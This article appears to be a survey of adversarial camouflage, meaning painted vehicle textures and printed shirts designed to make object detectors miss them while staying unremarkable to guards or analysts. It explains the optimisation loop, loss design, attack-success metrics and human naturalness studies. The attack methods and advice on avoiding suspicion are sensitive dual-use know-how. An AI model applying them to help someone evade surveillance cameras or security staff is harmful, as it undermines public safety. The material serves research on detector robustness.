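# Adversarial camouflage that looks ordinary: the trade-off between human inconspicuousness and detector evasion

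## How a painted surface fools a detector

Adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern that makes an object detector miss the object it covers or mislabel it. A detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object in a picture and gives it a label such as "car" or "person". Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and drones use detectors. The pattern covers much or all of the object, usually a vehicle and sometimes a person's clothes. A pattern with the same purpose that covers only one small area is called an adversarial patch. Both developed from adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes these as inputs with changes too small for people to see that still lead a network to false predictions.

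Adversarial camouflage on a real object is usually visible. The strongest early patterns were garish mosaics and blotches that a person would notice immediately, even when they fooled the detector. Researchers have since looked for patterns that fool the detector but still pass for paint, graffiti, decals or scenery. It is still unclear how much this disguise weakens the attack.

### What a detector returns, and what counts as a miss

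Many vehicle-camouflage researchers still optimise against YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. For each bounding box, YOLOv3 returns the centre coordinates, the width and height, an objectness score that estimates whether the box holds any object, and class probabilities for 80 kinds of object, including "car" (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021, *FCA*).

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box matches the true box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels to the right. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With a 40-pixel error it would be 0.43. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the box would count as correct with the 20-pixel error but not with the 40-pixel error.

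The detector found that car in all four pictures and raised no false alarms. Suppose somebody then paints the car and takes the four pictures again.

| Picture | Box labelled "car" | Confidence | IoU with the car | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on the car, 20 pixels off | 0.90 | 0.67 | yes |
| 2 | on a roadside skip | 0.70 | 0 | no |
| 3 | on the car | 0.45 | 0.80 | yes |
| 4 | none | – | – | no |

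Average precision at this threshold, written AP@0.5 or AP50, summarizes the list in one number. The calculation takes the boxes in order of confidence and tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of the four cars found so far). After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 0.25. The second box, on the skip, is wrong. The third is correct, which brings precision to 0.67 and recall to 0.5. Recall stays at 0.5 because no box lands on the other two cars. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which here is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.42. The unpainted car scored 1, and a lower AP means a stronger attack.

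Attack success rate (ASR), a cruder measure, is the share of pictures in which the detector fails to recognise the target correctly, here two out of four, or 50%. Each paper sets its own rule for what counts as a success. Wang and colleagues count vehicles that the detector found before they were painted but misses or mislabels afterwards. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts every picture in which the paint pushes the detector's confidence below 50%. By that rule picture 3 is also a success, so the same paint scores 75%.

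### The optimisation loop

Nobody designs these patterns by eye. A program finds them inside a simulation, by repeated small corrections. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, write the loop out in a form that much of the field shares:

1. Take a 3D model of the vehicle. It has a mesh, which fixes the shape, and a texture T, a flat image that wraps around the mesh like a printed skin. T often starts as random noise. A mask keeps it off parts such as windows, tyres and lights.
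2. Choose a camera position. A renderer works out which point of the texture each pixel of the picture shows, and copies the colour from there.
3. Paste the rendered vehicle onto a street scene, usually from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. If S is 1 on the vehicle and 0 elsewhere, the picture is S × vehicle + (1 − S) × background.
4. Run the detector on the picture and compute a loss, a single number that is high when the detector finds the car.
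5. Compute the gradient, meaning how the loss would change if each colour in T changed slightly. Shift every colour a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then go back to step 2 with another view.

This loop keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts the picture to defeat the detector, whereas training adjusts a network's weights to suit the pictures. Liang and colleagues ran the loop for three passes over 20,000 simulated images.

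Step 5 needs a renderer that gradients can pass through, and ordinary game-engine renderers block them. *CAMOU* (Zhang et al., 2019) instead trained a second network to imitate the simulator and detector together, then searched for the pattern that minimised that network's predicted detection score. Later methods use differentiable renderers and compute the gradient directly.

The loss in step 4 decides what the program is looking for. A typical one comes from Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*. For each box it computes a score

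s = IoU × objectness × class confidence

and then takes the box with the highest score and sets

L = −log(1 − s).

The IoU factor ties the score to the target, so a good box around another car counts for little. Objectness and class confidence are the detector's estimates that something is there and that it is a car. Because the three are multiplied, the attack needs only one of them near zero, so it can work by making the detector find nothing, label the car a "boat", or put the box in the wrong place. If the best box has an IoU of 0.9, objectness of 0.95 and class confidence of 0.9, the score s is 0.77 and the loss is 1.47. If a new texture cuts the class confidence to 0.1, both s and the loss fall to 0.09. The logarithm makes the loss steepest where s is close to 1, so the views in which the detector still does well influence the texture most.

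Wang and colleagues add the three loss terms with weights instead of multiplying them, and also test each term alone. The IoU term alone gave an ASR of 91% on YOLOv5, a later model in the YOLO series, but only about 55% on Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, two detectors of a different design. The class term alone was less effective on YOLOv5 (83%) but more effective on the other two (65% and 68%). The choice of loss therefore affects how well a pattern works on detectors other than the one used to create it.

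### Surviving changes of view, distance and light

Whoever paints the car cannot choose where the camera will stand. A texture that works in one picture is therefore of little use, and the loop has to lower the average loss over many. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, give the standard objective, which goes by the name expectation over transformations:

minimise over T the average of L(T, c) over all conditions c,

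where c is one combination of camera height, direction, distance and lighting.

The same paint has to work under every viewing condition. Liang and colleagues point out that a colour change that helps from one side may hurt from another, and the two corrections partly cancel in a plain average. A distant car also covers fewer pixels, so fewer points of the texture are corrected.

Detectors are hard to fool from some angles whatever the pattern. When Liang and colleagues tested the FCA pattern on YOLOv3, AP@0.5 was 93% with the camera at ground level and 3% with the camera 60 degrees up. At ground level the camera sees the tyres, which the camouflage doesn't cover. But the camouflage doesn't account for all of the drop at 60 degrees, because AP@0.5 there is only 45% even for an unpainted car. An average over viewing angles therefore combines the effect of the camouflage with the effect of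 the angle.

Light matters as much. Lou and colleagues printed several patterns on stickers and put them on a 1:24 model car. Liang and colleagues' pattern had cut YOLOv3's AP to about 0.02 in their own simulation, but on the model car the AP was 0.23 in normal light and 0.82 in low light. The bare car scored about 0.91 in both. Lou and colleagues optimized their pattern more often on the conditions where it worked worst, and its AP ranged from 0.18 to 0.36.

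### White-box and black-box tests

The gradients in the loop all come from one particular detector, but an attacker may not know which detector will be used on the finished car. Yan and Yin call an attack white-box when the attacker has knowledge of the model and black-box when the model's workings are hidden. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on one model and uses it against another. Camouflage papers mostly report transfer attacks. Their white-box score is for the detector used in the loop, and their black-box scores are for detectors that were not.

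Patterns usually work less well on detectors they were not optimised against. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the texture exploits quirks of one detector that others do not share, so they optimise against four dissimilar detectors at once. The loss was large when Lou and colleagues tested their pattern on DINO and GLIP, two large vision models. The pattern cut YOLOv3's AP@0.5 from 0.53 to 0.02 in simulation, but DINO's only from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. They say it compromises even the most advanced systems, which seems too strong a claim when DINO and GLIP kept between 70% and 85% of their scores.

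### CAMOU, FCA and DTA

Three patterns recur as baselines in this literature, though all three are now outdated as attacks. *CAMOU* (2019) established the idea of learning a vehicle pattern in a simulator. Wang and colleagues followed in September 2021 with the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA), which optimises the texture of the full body directly. Some earlier patterns had covered only parts such as the roof, bonnet and doors, which weakened them when those parts were out of view. Others, including CAMOU, repeated one small pattern over the whole vehicle, which Wang and colleagues argued may also fail at long range and from some angles. In simulation, FCA reduced the share of pictures with a correct detection from 92% to 32% on YOLOv5 and from 86% to 34% on Faster R-CNN. Across 144 photographs of a toy car, the share fell from 100% to 65% on YOLOv5 and from 89% to 24% on Faster R-CNN.

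*DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, March 2022) trained a network to reproduce the shadows and reflections that simpler renderers left out. Its camouflage pattern is a tile of 16 by 16 pixels that repeats over the whole car, which makes it easy to apply and keeps it looking similar from different angles. The researchers optimised one version against each of two detectors, and AP@0.5 fell from 0.98 to 0.34 on EfficientDet and from 0.99 to 0.76 on YOLOv4. A random coloured pattern lowered the scores to 0.62 on EfficientDet and 0.89 on YOLOv4, so roughly half of the effect came from painting the car in an unusual pattern rather than from optimising that pattern.

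Later papers have rerun both patterns against YOLOv3, with these AP@0.5 scores:

| Rerun by | Unpainted car | FCA | DTA | Strongest pattern tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Liang and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Lou and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

Scores can be compared within a row but hardly at all between rows, because the papers differ in their camera positions, weather and renderers. FCA, for example, looks fairly effective in one row and nearly useless in another. Lou and colleagues include views from directly overhead, which probably explains why even their unpainted car scores so low. (A second table in their paper gives DTA 0.19, apparently because two columns were swapped.)

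### Why the patterns come out garish

Neither the loss from *CNCA* nor the average over conditions accounts for a human viewer. A digital attack on an image file normally keeps every pixel close to its original value so that the change is invisible. Physical attacks drop this limit. Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unnoticed Yet Effective* that making a pattern work across many views often means relaxing such restrictions, which produces exaggerated features. Lyu and colleagues add that the loop sets colours pixel by pixel, with no prior information about what a natural surface looks like. Very few of the textures that lower the score resemble a paint job, and the program does not favour those that do.

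The need to work through real cameras probably also favours conspicuous patterns, since glare, fog and distance wash out faint contrasts. Liu and colleagues observe, however, that fine pixel noise blurs away between the car and the camera, so they penalise abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels to keep the attack effective. The resulting pattern is smoother but can still be very conspicuous.

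FCA also has a smoothness penalty, which Wang and colleagues included to make the pattern look natural. The penalty lowered ASR by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the detector. They wrote that the result "seems natural to humans", but reported no test with people. When Xie and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate seven camouflages for naturalness, FCA came fifth with a mean of 3.1 and CAMOU last with 1.6, compared with 6.3 for a pattern that simply imitated the background. Suryanto and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation of DTA that they had not considered whether the pattern would look suspicious to a person.

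### The person on the other side

The human observer may be a passer-by, a guard at a gate, an analyst going through aerial photographs or a drone operator. A passer-by sees the car close up for a few seconds, while an analyst sees it small and from above but can zoom in and look again. *VFACamou* (2026), a method for patterned clothing, assumes drone reconnaissance and dismisses unnatural-looking textures as impossible to deploy in real scenes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) defines the task as both lowering detector performance and staying inconspicuous to human observers.

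People can undo the attack. A guard can stop a car that the gate camera failed to register, and an analyst can mark by hand a vehicle that the software missed. Suryanto and colleagues, following *CAMOU*, point out that tampering with a road sign is an offence and the authorities are likely to remove it, whereas painting a car is legal. An adversarial pattern can stay on the road as long as people take it for an odd paint job.

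## Different meanings of "inconspicuous"

A guard may let an adversarially painted car through because he didn't see it, because he mistook it for a plumber's van, or because he noticed its odd graphics but didn't care. A pattern that is good at producing one of these outcomes may be bad at producing another, but researchers tend to use a single word, usually "stealthy" or "natural", for all three.

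*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, lists four ways to improve "stealthiness": make the change smaller, confine it to fewer pixels, disguise it, or make it look natural. It says a natural look makes the change "more invisible", although the methods in that group don't limit the change's size. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), another survey, likewise says that camouflage that looks more natural has better "imperceptibility". *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2025) distinguishes the two ideas, saying that earlier patterns look natural but "still lack true stealthiness", which apparently means that they stand out from their surroundings. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* defines stealthiness as "perceptual realism", which covers both fitting the scene and not drawing the eye. These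 are different properties, since a yellow taxi looks ordinary on a street but is painted to draw the eye.

### Five aims

Biologists classify animal camouflage by the stage at which it makes a predator fail. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* (Huang and Caro, 2023) lists the defences in the order of an attack, in which an animal first tries to avoid detection and, if that fails, to avoid identification. Human observers require a further stage, avoiding suspicion, because a guard who has identified a car usually lets it pass unless something about it bothers him, whereas a bird that has identified a moth usually eats it. Including this stage and invisible changes to image files, there are five aims to distinguish.

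| Aim | It succeeds if | Viewer it has to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Too small to see | a person comparing the object before and after cannot tell which is which | someone who knows the original |
| Unseen | a person searching the scene misses the object or takes much longer to find it | a searcher, such as an analyst with aerial photographs |
| Hard to parse | a person sees patches but misjudges the object's outline, size or heading | someone with a distant or brief view |
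| Mistaken for something else | a person confidently names the wrong thing | someone familiar with the thing it imitates |
| Unsuspected | a person sees what the object is and does not look twice, ask or report it | anyone able to intervene, such as a guard |

"Inconspicuous" can mean too small to see in attacks on image files, where the attacker starts from a given picture and may alter it only in ways no person could detect. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call such a change an indistinguishable perturbation. They looked for a real product or system where an attacker would need one and found no compelling example. A subtler change may be easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can often use a visible one.

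Attacks usually enforce invisibility by capping how far pixel values may change, but this cap is a poor measure of what people notice. For example, shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel changes the pixel values a lot, but people barely notice the shift. The aim of making a change invisible hardly applies to a vehicle, because observers don't have the unpainted car beside it for comparison.

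An object goes unseen when it matches its background. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* (Galloway, Green et al., 2020) defines background matching as sharing the colour, contrast, lightness and pattern of one or more backgrounds. An animal loses this benefit when it leaves the patch it matches, and movement generally gives it away. Even if its body matches perfectly, a predator can still detect its outline. Background matching suits cars poorly for the same reasons. They move between backgrounds, cast large shadows, and have windows and tyres that the pattern usually leaves bare.

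Disruptive patterns use strongly contrasting patches to obscure an animal's outline. *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping* explains that a predator may see pieces of the animal without realising that they belong to something edible. Biologists are inconsistent about whether this prevents detection or identification. For example, Huang and Caro's table lists disruptive markings under avoiding detection, but their text puts them under avoiding identification.

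The distinction matters for vehicles, because a pattern can distort a shape without hiding it. In the First World War, navies painted ships in large angular shapes of contrasting colours, a scheme known as dazzle. According to Motor1's *Discover The Science Behind Car Camouflage*, dazzle broke up the ship's profile as seen through a periscope and could make its heading hard to judge. The pattern could therefore help a ship even when a submarine commander saw it clearly, because he might still misjudge its course.

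Masquerade, the biologists' term for resembling an uninteresting object such as a twig, works after the predator has seen the animal. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* describes the experiment that best shows how masquerade differs from background matching. Researchers put twig-like caterpillars on a blank background, where there was nothing to blend into, and offered them to domestic chicks. Chicks that had met twigs before approached more slowly and handled the caterpillars more cautiously than chicks that had not, so the protection came from what the chicks had learned about twigs.

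In the field, masquerade can be hard to distinguish from going unseen. Galloway and colleagues give the example of cuttlefish that take on the colour and texture of nearby rocks, where it is difficult to show whether a predator sees a rock or sees nothing. Masquerade is also easy to confuse with a detector's wrong label, which people need not share. Xie and colleagues illustrate an earlier camouflage, UPC, that led a detector to label a car "bird", but they give the human response as "suspicious".

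An object can also be inconspicuous because people see it, identify it correctly and ignore it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried this on road signs, using black and white stickers shaped like graffiti. Most people expect to see graffiti on a street and disregard it, so the researchers intended the attack to "hide in the human psyche". In video filmed from a moving car, the stickers made a classifier (a network that labels a whole picture without drawing boxes) misread a stop sign as the sign they had chosen in 84.8% of frames. Gilmer and colleagues object that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which needs no machine learning and also happens by accident.

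Gilmer and colleagues' example shows how loose the requirement can be. Suppose that several people banned from a site want to get one of them past its face-recognition cameras. Guards patrol the site but don't know the banned faces. They only check that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The disguise has to look like a real person with a mostly uncovered face, but it doesn't have to resemble the wearer. If no guards are watching, it doesn't have to look like a real person either.

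### Test cars and itasha cars

Carmakers have to drive unreleased models on public roads, so they wrap them in black and white swirls or checks to keep the design secret. The wrap hides the car's shape but not its presence. Designers and engineers want the bodywork to look flat, without visible creases. Dave Pericak, then chief engineer of the Ford Mustang, says in Autoblog's *How and why automakers work hard to camouflage their cars* (2014) that "You've gotta fool the eye, the camera and the software". A former car designer, writing in The Autopian's *Here's How Automakers Develop Test Car Camouflage To Hide Precious Secrets*, describes adding plastic and foam under the wrap to change the car's form, and using black paint to fake grilles and vents that the real car didn't have.

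The wrap works moderately well as a disruptive pattern. The designer's car stayed secret until days before its launch, when a contract painter photographed it uncovered in a paint booth. But Brenda Priddy, who photographs prototypes for a living, told Autoblog that the contrast helps cameras focus and that simple adjustments in photo-editing software bring out the hidden contours. The wrap also attracts attention. "Basically, those wraps yell out, 'Here I am!'" she said, and Xie and colleagues likewise object that the pattern signals a deliberate attempt at camouflage.

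Carmakers that want a test vehicle to go unnoticed give it a false identity instead. General Motors disguised two of its Express test vans as an airline shuttle and a plumber's van, although Motor1 says this may have been a joke. The Autopian's designer planned to cover a new electric model with the moulded plastic pieces that disguised a sister brand's test car, add fake exhaust tips and register it as the other brand's vehicle, so that anyone who looked up the number plate would find false information. The company cancelled both cars before trying the plan. These disguises resemble masquerade more than any other kind of camouflage, because the viewer sees a vehicle but misidentifies it.

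An *itasha*, the Japanese name for a car covered in flashy anime artwork, shows the opposite combination. It is at least as eye-catching as a test-car wrap, but Xie and colleagues argue that people read it as artistic expression. In their illustration, a detector labels both vehicles "car", while the human response is "suspicious" for the test car and "fancy" for the itasha. These responses don't come from a survey, but the contrast seems right, since people can explain the itasha by its owner's liking for anime.

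Whether a viewer can explain a pattern may matter more than how bright it is. Someone who knows about prototypes can explain the wrap on a test car, and wouldn't conclude that the driver was trying to evade a detector. The wrap would still attract photographers, and a guard might well ask why a prototype was at his gate. Calling a pattern "suspicious" is therefore incomplete without saying what the viewer suspects someone of, which depends on what the viewer knows.

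A single naturalness score can miss the difference between looking unusual and looking suspicious. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an AI model, to score camouflage, their example of a 10 was an ordinary purple bus and their example of a 0 was a car with "a colorful pattern". An itasha car could easily score near 0, although hardly anyone would suspect its driver of hiding.

### Forest camouflage in a city

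A pickup truck in woodland print matches nothing around it in a supermarket car park, and the print probably makes it easier to find. The blotches may still break up its outline, but that also depends on the background. *Snake markings facilitate diverse anti-predator functions depending on habitat and viewing angle* compared model snakes as foxes and kites would see them. On heathland and meadow, zigzags and spots broke up the edges of brown snakes significantly more than plain colouring did, but not on the other backgrounds tested.

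A vehicle can fail to match its background without arousing suspicion. Most shoppers would assume the pickup's owner is a hunter or likes the look, but the same print on an unmarked van parked outside an embassy could make people suspicious. Whether it does depends on the place, the type of vehicle and the person looking.

### The Weckert shirt and the Swearingen wraps

Two projects from 2026 target detectors and make almost no concession to human viewers. One is Digital Camouflage, a shirt covered in blurry, flowery blobs of green and pink, which the artist Simon Weckert made in response to AI surveillance cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy spot in Berlin. Weckert says in Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* that he optimised the colours and shapes "against the machine rather than the human eye". In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses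 AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing before a camera that drew a green box around him labelled "PERSON". The box vanished when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* replicated the effect with a similar browser-based detector and called the shirt "incredibly conspicuous to the human eye".

Those demonstrations show only that the shirt can work on YOLO detectors. Weckert says he can't claim that it works on the police cameras, because the police haven't disclosed what software they use.

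By the table above, the shirt is not unseen, and it isn't meant to be. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) describes its wearer as "present to every human eye, absent to the model" and wants the shirt to be a visible signal that not everyone consents to being read by machines. It is less clear whether the shirt is unsuspected. Loud shirts are common, so a stranger has little reason to suspect the wearer, but a police officer who has read about the project sees someone dodging the cameras. Publicity could therefore make the same shirt more suspicious. Weckert also plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO, which would make the designs harder for officers to keep up with but give them more reason to try.

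Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, has applied a similar idea to cars. His noRecognition project had its first public test in August 2026 at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, where a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns on it drove past a number plate camera made by Flock, which supplies police. Swearingen says that the test proved the pattern effective and that his model's patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. TechSpot gives no detection rates for the drive, and Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* says his material has little technical detail. He is keeping his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't quickly build defences.

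The wrap is only supposed to keep the software from detecting the car. The camera still records it, so an officer who watched the footage would see a small Toyota in a very unusual wrap. Swearingen also wants his patterns to be large and clear enough to work at a distance, which probably makes them easier for people to spot. People might take the car for an itasha car or an advertisement, but a witness could easily describe it afterwards.

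### When one aim defeats another

A hatchback covered in large white and orange surf-shop decals would go unnoticed in a beach car park but stand out to an analyst looking at an aerial photograph of farmland. Dull green and brown paint would make the car harder for the analyst to spot but could look odd at the beach, especially with the patches of contrast that a detector attack tends to need. The chameleon-like approach in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack*, which copies a vehicle's immediate surroundings, has a related problem, since a moving vehicle would need continual repainting.

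Some animals get around the conflict by looking different at different distances. The cinnabar moth caterpillar has orange and black stripes that blend into a dull brown from far away, which makes the caterpillar hard for birds to find. Up close, the stripes are vivid and warn birds that it is toxic. A car with fine stripes could similarly look dull from the air and decorated from the pavement. But if the stripes blur together in the analyst's photograph, they are also blurred for a detector working on the same photograph, and would fool it only if their average colour did.

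Masquerade conflicts with disruption. A fake plumber's van fools people because they immediately recognize it as a plumber's van, and patches that break up its outline or lettering would spoil the disguise.

Stickers that make an adversarial pattern pass for ordinary decoration can also make a car easier to trace. *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a 2024 company presentation about Flock's "Vehicle Fingerprint" feature, which lets police search for cars by their decals, bumper stickers and roof racks even without a full number plate. If the software recognises the car in even a few pictures, the stickers may help police link those pictures.

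### Which aim fits which setting

For a car on a city street, in a car park or at a staffed gate, the realistic aim is to avoid suspicion. People will see the car whatever its colour, but they are used to advertising, graffiti, decals and garish designs. The relevant test is whether they would stop the driver or report the car, and a rating of how natural the paint looks is only a proxy for that. Imitating a particular kind of vehicle, such as a courier's van, can also work, but it fails once somebody asks for the paperwork.

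Background matching suits a vehicle that stays parked in one kind of terrain while people search for it from the air. If the vehicle has to move, or the observer is far away and has only a moment to look, a disruptive pattern makes more sense because it doesn't have to match any one place exactly. In a war zone, an obviously military pattern may also look unsuspicious, but that is little help if the observer is looking for military vehicles.

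Requiring changes to be too small to see makes sense for image files that somebody might compare with the originals, but it is a poor standard for paint. When "imperceptibility" is claimed for a visible pattern, the word probably means something closer to naturalness.

When nobody is watching the cameras live, a garish pattern may work as well as a discreet one. The Weckert shirt and the Swearingen wraps fit that setting best. But an investigator with plenty of time may later go through the stored video, and an unusual pattern would then make the wearer or the car easier to follow from one recording to the next.

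## How people's reactions are measured

Many researchers who call a physical attack natural or stealthy never test the claim on other people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 attacks, including patches, altered road signs, clothing and vehicle paint. Researchers had claimed that 20 of these attacks looked natural or that people wouldn't notice them, but for 11 of the 20 they reported no experiment to support the claim.

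The count of eleven may be too low. The tables in the *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness* mark 21 papers as making the claim but list a way of checking it for only six.

Five papers report tests with people, but the tasks differed. In one, participants identified the object, and in another they ranked patches. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), which introduced a method called AdvCam, showed 130 people one picture at a time and asked whether it was "natural and realistic". They said yes to 81% of the AdvCam pictures, 77% of pictures with faint pixel noise, and 19% of pictures with a conventional adversarial patch. Every picture was an attack, so the study didn't measure how often people would have accepted an untouched photograph.

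### The PAN ratings

Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset to compare attacks under the same conditions. They rendered seven versions of a car in the CARLA simulator: one unpainted, one with a harmless picture painted on it, and five with attacks. Each version appears from eight directions, four heights and three distances, at a crossroads and in a car park, by day and by night. That makes 384 pictures per version and 2,688 in all.

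The raters were 126 people from a university campus, with an average age of 22. Each of them rated 320 pictures. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the person looked. The screen then went dark and the person pressed a key from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). Fifteen people rated each picture, and at least ten ratings per picture passed the quality checks.

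| Version of the car | Does a picture disguise the attack? | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | no attack | 3.93 |
| Harmless painted picture | no attack | 2.85 |
| MeshAdv | no | 2.77 |
| UPC | yes | 2.48 |
| AdvCam | yes | 2.44 |
| DAS | yes | 2.30 |
| CAMOU | no | 2.13 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that even the best attack scored far below the unpainted car, but so did harmless pictures. Painting a cat or a smiley face on the car lowered its score by 1.08 points, and the best attack scored only 0.08 points below the harmless pictures. Even CAMOU, the worst attack, scored 0.72 points below them, a smaller gap than the one between the harmless pictures and bare paint. The raters seem to have marked cars down mostly for having something odd on them, whether or not it was an attack.

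An attack meant to pass for decoration should be compared with a decorated car, and by that standard MeshAdv looks almost as natural as a harmless picture. But the standard is low. The pictures included Pikachu and Hello Kitty, and participants commented on how strangely Pikachu was stuck on. A professionally designed wrap would probably have scored higher, widening the gap with MeshAdv.

MeshAdv also scored higher than all three attacks that used a picture as a disguise. The papers that introduced two of those, AdvCam and DAS, reported tests with people as evidence that the attacks looked natural. AdvCam's 81% approval and its 2.44 out of 5 came from different pictures and questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of the method.

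### Camera position, choice of picture and gaze

Viewing conditions affected the ratings more than the choice of picture did. Changing the angle, distance or light raised naturalness by up to 35%, while replacing the original picture with a cat, the highest-rated picture, improved UPC by 8%, AdvCam by 6% and DAS by 5%. Cars looked more natural from farther away and in better light, but the choice between crossroads and car park made no significant difference. The best angle is unclear because the paper and its supplement give conflicting values for the camera's height and direction.

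The viewing conditions also changed which attack looked more natural. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from some directions. A researcher who compares two patterns from a single camera position could therefore unintentionally favour either one. Li and colleagues recommend a standard set of ten views that preserves the overall ranking. According to the supplement's labels, all ten show the car from steeply above or directly overhead. A drone operator would see a car from roughly these angles, but a pedestrian or a guard at a gate would not.

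A small study in the supplement suggests that a picture can look natural by itself but less natural on a car. Fourteen people compared ten pictures in pairs and chose the more natural one, and another fourteen chose which would look more natural on a car. The first group's favourites were a flower, a bird and a cat, while the second group's were a cat, a dog and Pikachu. This casts doubt on the argument, made in 11 of the 20 papers in the audit, that an attack is natural because it closely imitates a natural image.

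In the eye-tracking data, people gave lower ratings when their gaze was concentrated in one place or rested more on the vehicle. Li and colleagues suggest that a pattern could look more natural if it drew people's eyes away from the car. The evidence for this is weak, because an odd-looking car may attract the eye, in which case diverting the gaze wouldn't make it look less odd. Distance could also explain the link, since nearby cars fill more of the picture and got lower ratings. DAS is designed to avoid human attention, but people looked at it much as they looked at the other attacks.

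### What a rating is worth

PAN's raters were told to judge whether the picture was "natural and beautiful" in a real-world setting. Naturalness and beauty are different qualities, and rating them doesn't measure whether something looks suspicious. For example, a rusty van with mismatched doors is natural and ugly, but it wouldn't make a guard suspicious.

The raters also disagreed a lot. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 if all raters give each picture the same score and close to 0 if the scores barely depend on the picture. The ICC was 0.22 at first and rose to 0.34 after they removed the 9% of scores that fitted worst with the rest, but removing such scores will raise agreement in almost any data.

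Average ratings can be fairly reliable even when individual raters disagree. If 0.34 is the reliability of a single rating, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.84 for an average of ten. PAN's averages are therefore probably good enough to rank the attacks. They are less useful for predicting what happens when the driver meets one guard at a gate, because that guard may be much more suspicious than the average student.

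Scores from different papers can't be compared, because each paper has its own scale. *CapGen* (2024) asked people to rate patches from 1 ("not natural at all") to 7 ("very natural"). Its own patch averaged 4.6, a conventional adversarial patch 1.7, and an ordinary texture, included as a harmless baseline, 5.9. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) asked for marks out of 100, after noting that no suitable measure of naturalness existed. *MVPatch* (2023) devised its own naturalness score and set the threshold for "natural" at 75, based on feedback from 20 people.

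Ratings of the same method can change even within one paper. Xie and colleagues ran two rounds of ratings with what they describe as the same set-up. In the first, the patterns from LAP and NAP, two methods designed to look natural, both averaged 5.4, compared with 3.1 for FCA. In the second, LAP got 3.7 and NAP 3.5, both slightly below FCA's score in that round. The researchers don't explain the change. The second round included several more natural-looking patterns, so people may have judged LAP and NAP more harshly by comparison. If so, a method's score depends partly on which other methods the researchers include.

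### Scoring pictures without people

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use formulas instead. Reference-based metrics compare a picture with an original. SSIM, for example, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, while LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures. No-reference metrics score a picture without an original, usually with a network trained on people's ratings of blurred, noisy or compressed photographs.

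Li and colleagues tested 13 existing metrics against PAN's human ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 if a metric ranks the pictures in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. SSIM scored highest at 0.46, while LPIPS scored only 0.11. None of the no-reference metrics exceeded 0.27 before being trained on PAN.

Reference-based metrics give better scores to images that stay closer to the original, but a repainted car doesn't have to look like the original to seem ordinary. Respraying a white car dark blue changes almost every pixel on the bodywork, yet people would find the result ordinary. An exact original is also hard to get outdoors, where the light changes between photographs. Li and colleagues suggest that LPIPS also fails because adversarial patterns, which work by confusing neural networks, may corrupt the features it relies on.

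They recommend against using SSIM or LPIPS to measure the naturalness of physical attacks, although they consider SSIM the best fallback. Related work still does this. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which attacks robot-control models with patches, evaluated naturalness by pasting eight patches per method into ten scenes and applying both reference-based and no-reference metrics.

Li and colleagues also trained their own predictor, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), on PAN. A standard image network first turns the picture into a list of numbers. During training, DPA learns five more lists of the same length, one for each rating from 1 to 5. The closer the picture's list is to a rating's list, the more probability DPA gives that rating. The predicted score is the average of the five ratings weighted by those probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 for ratings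 1 to 5 give a score of 3.05.

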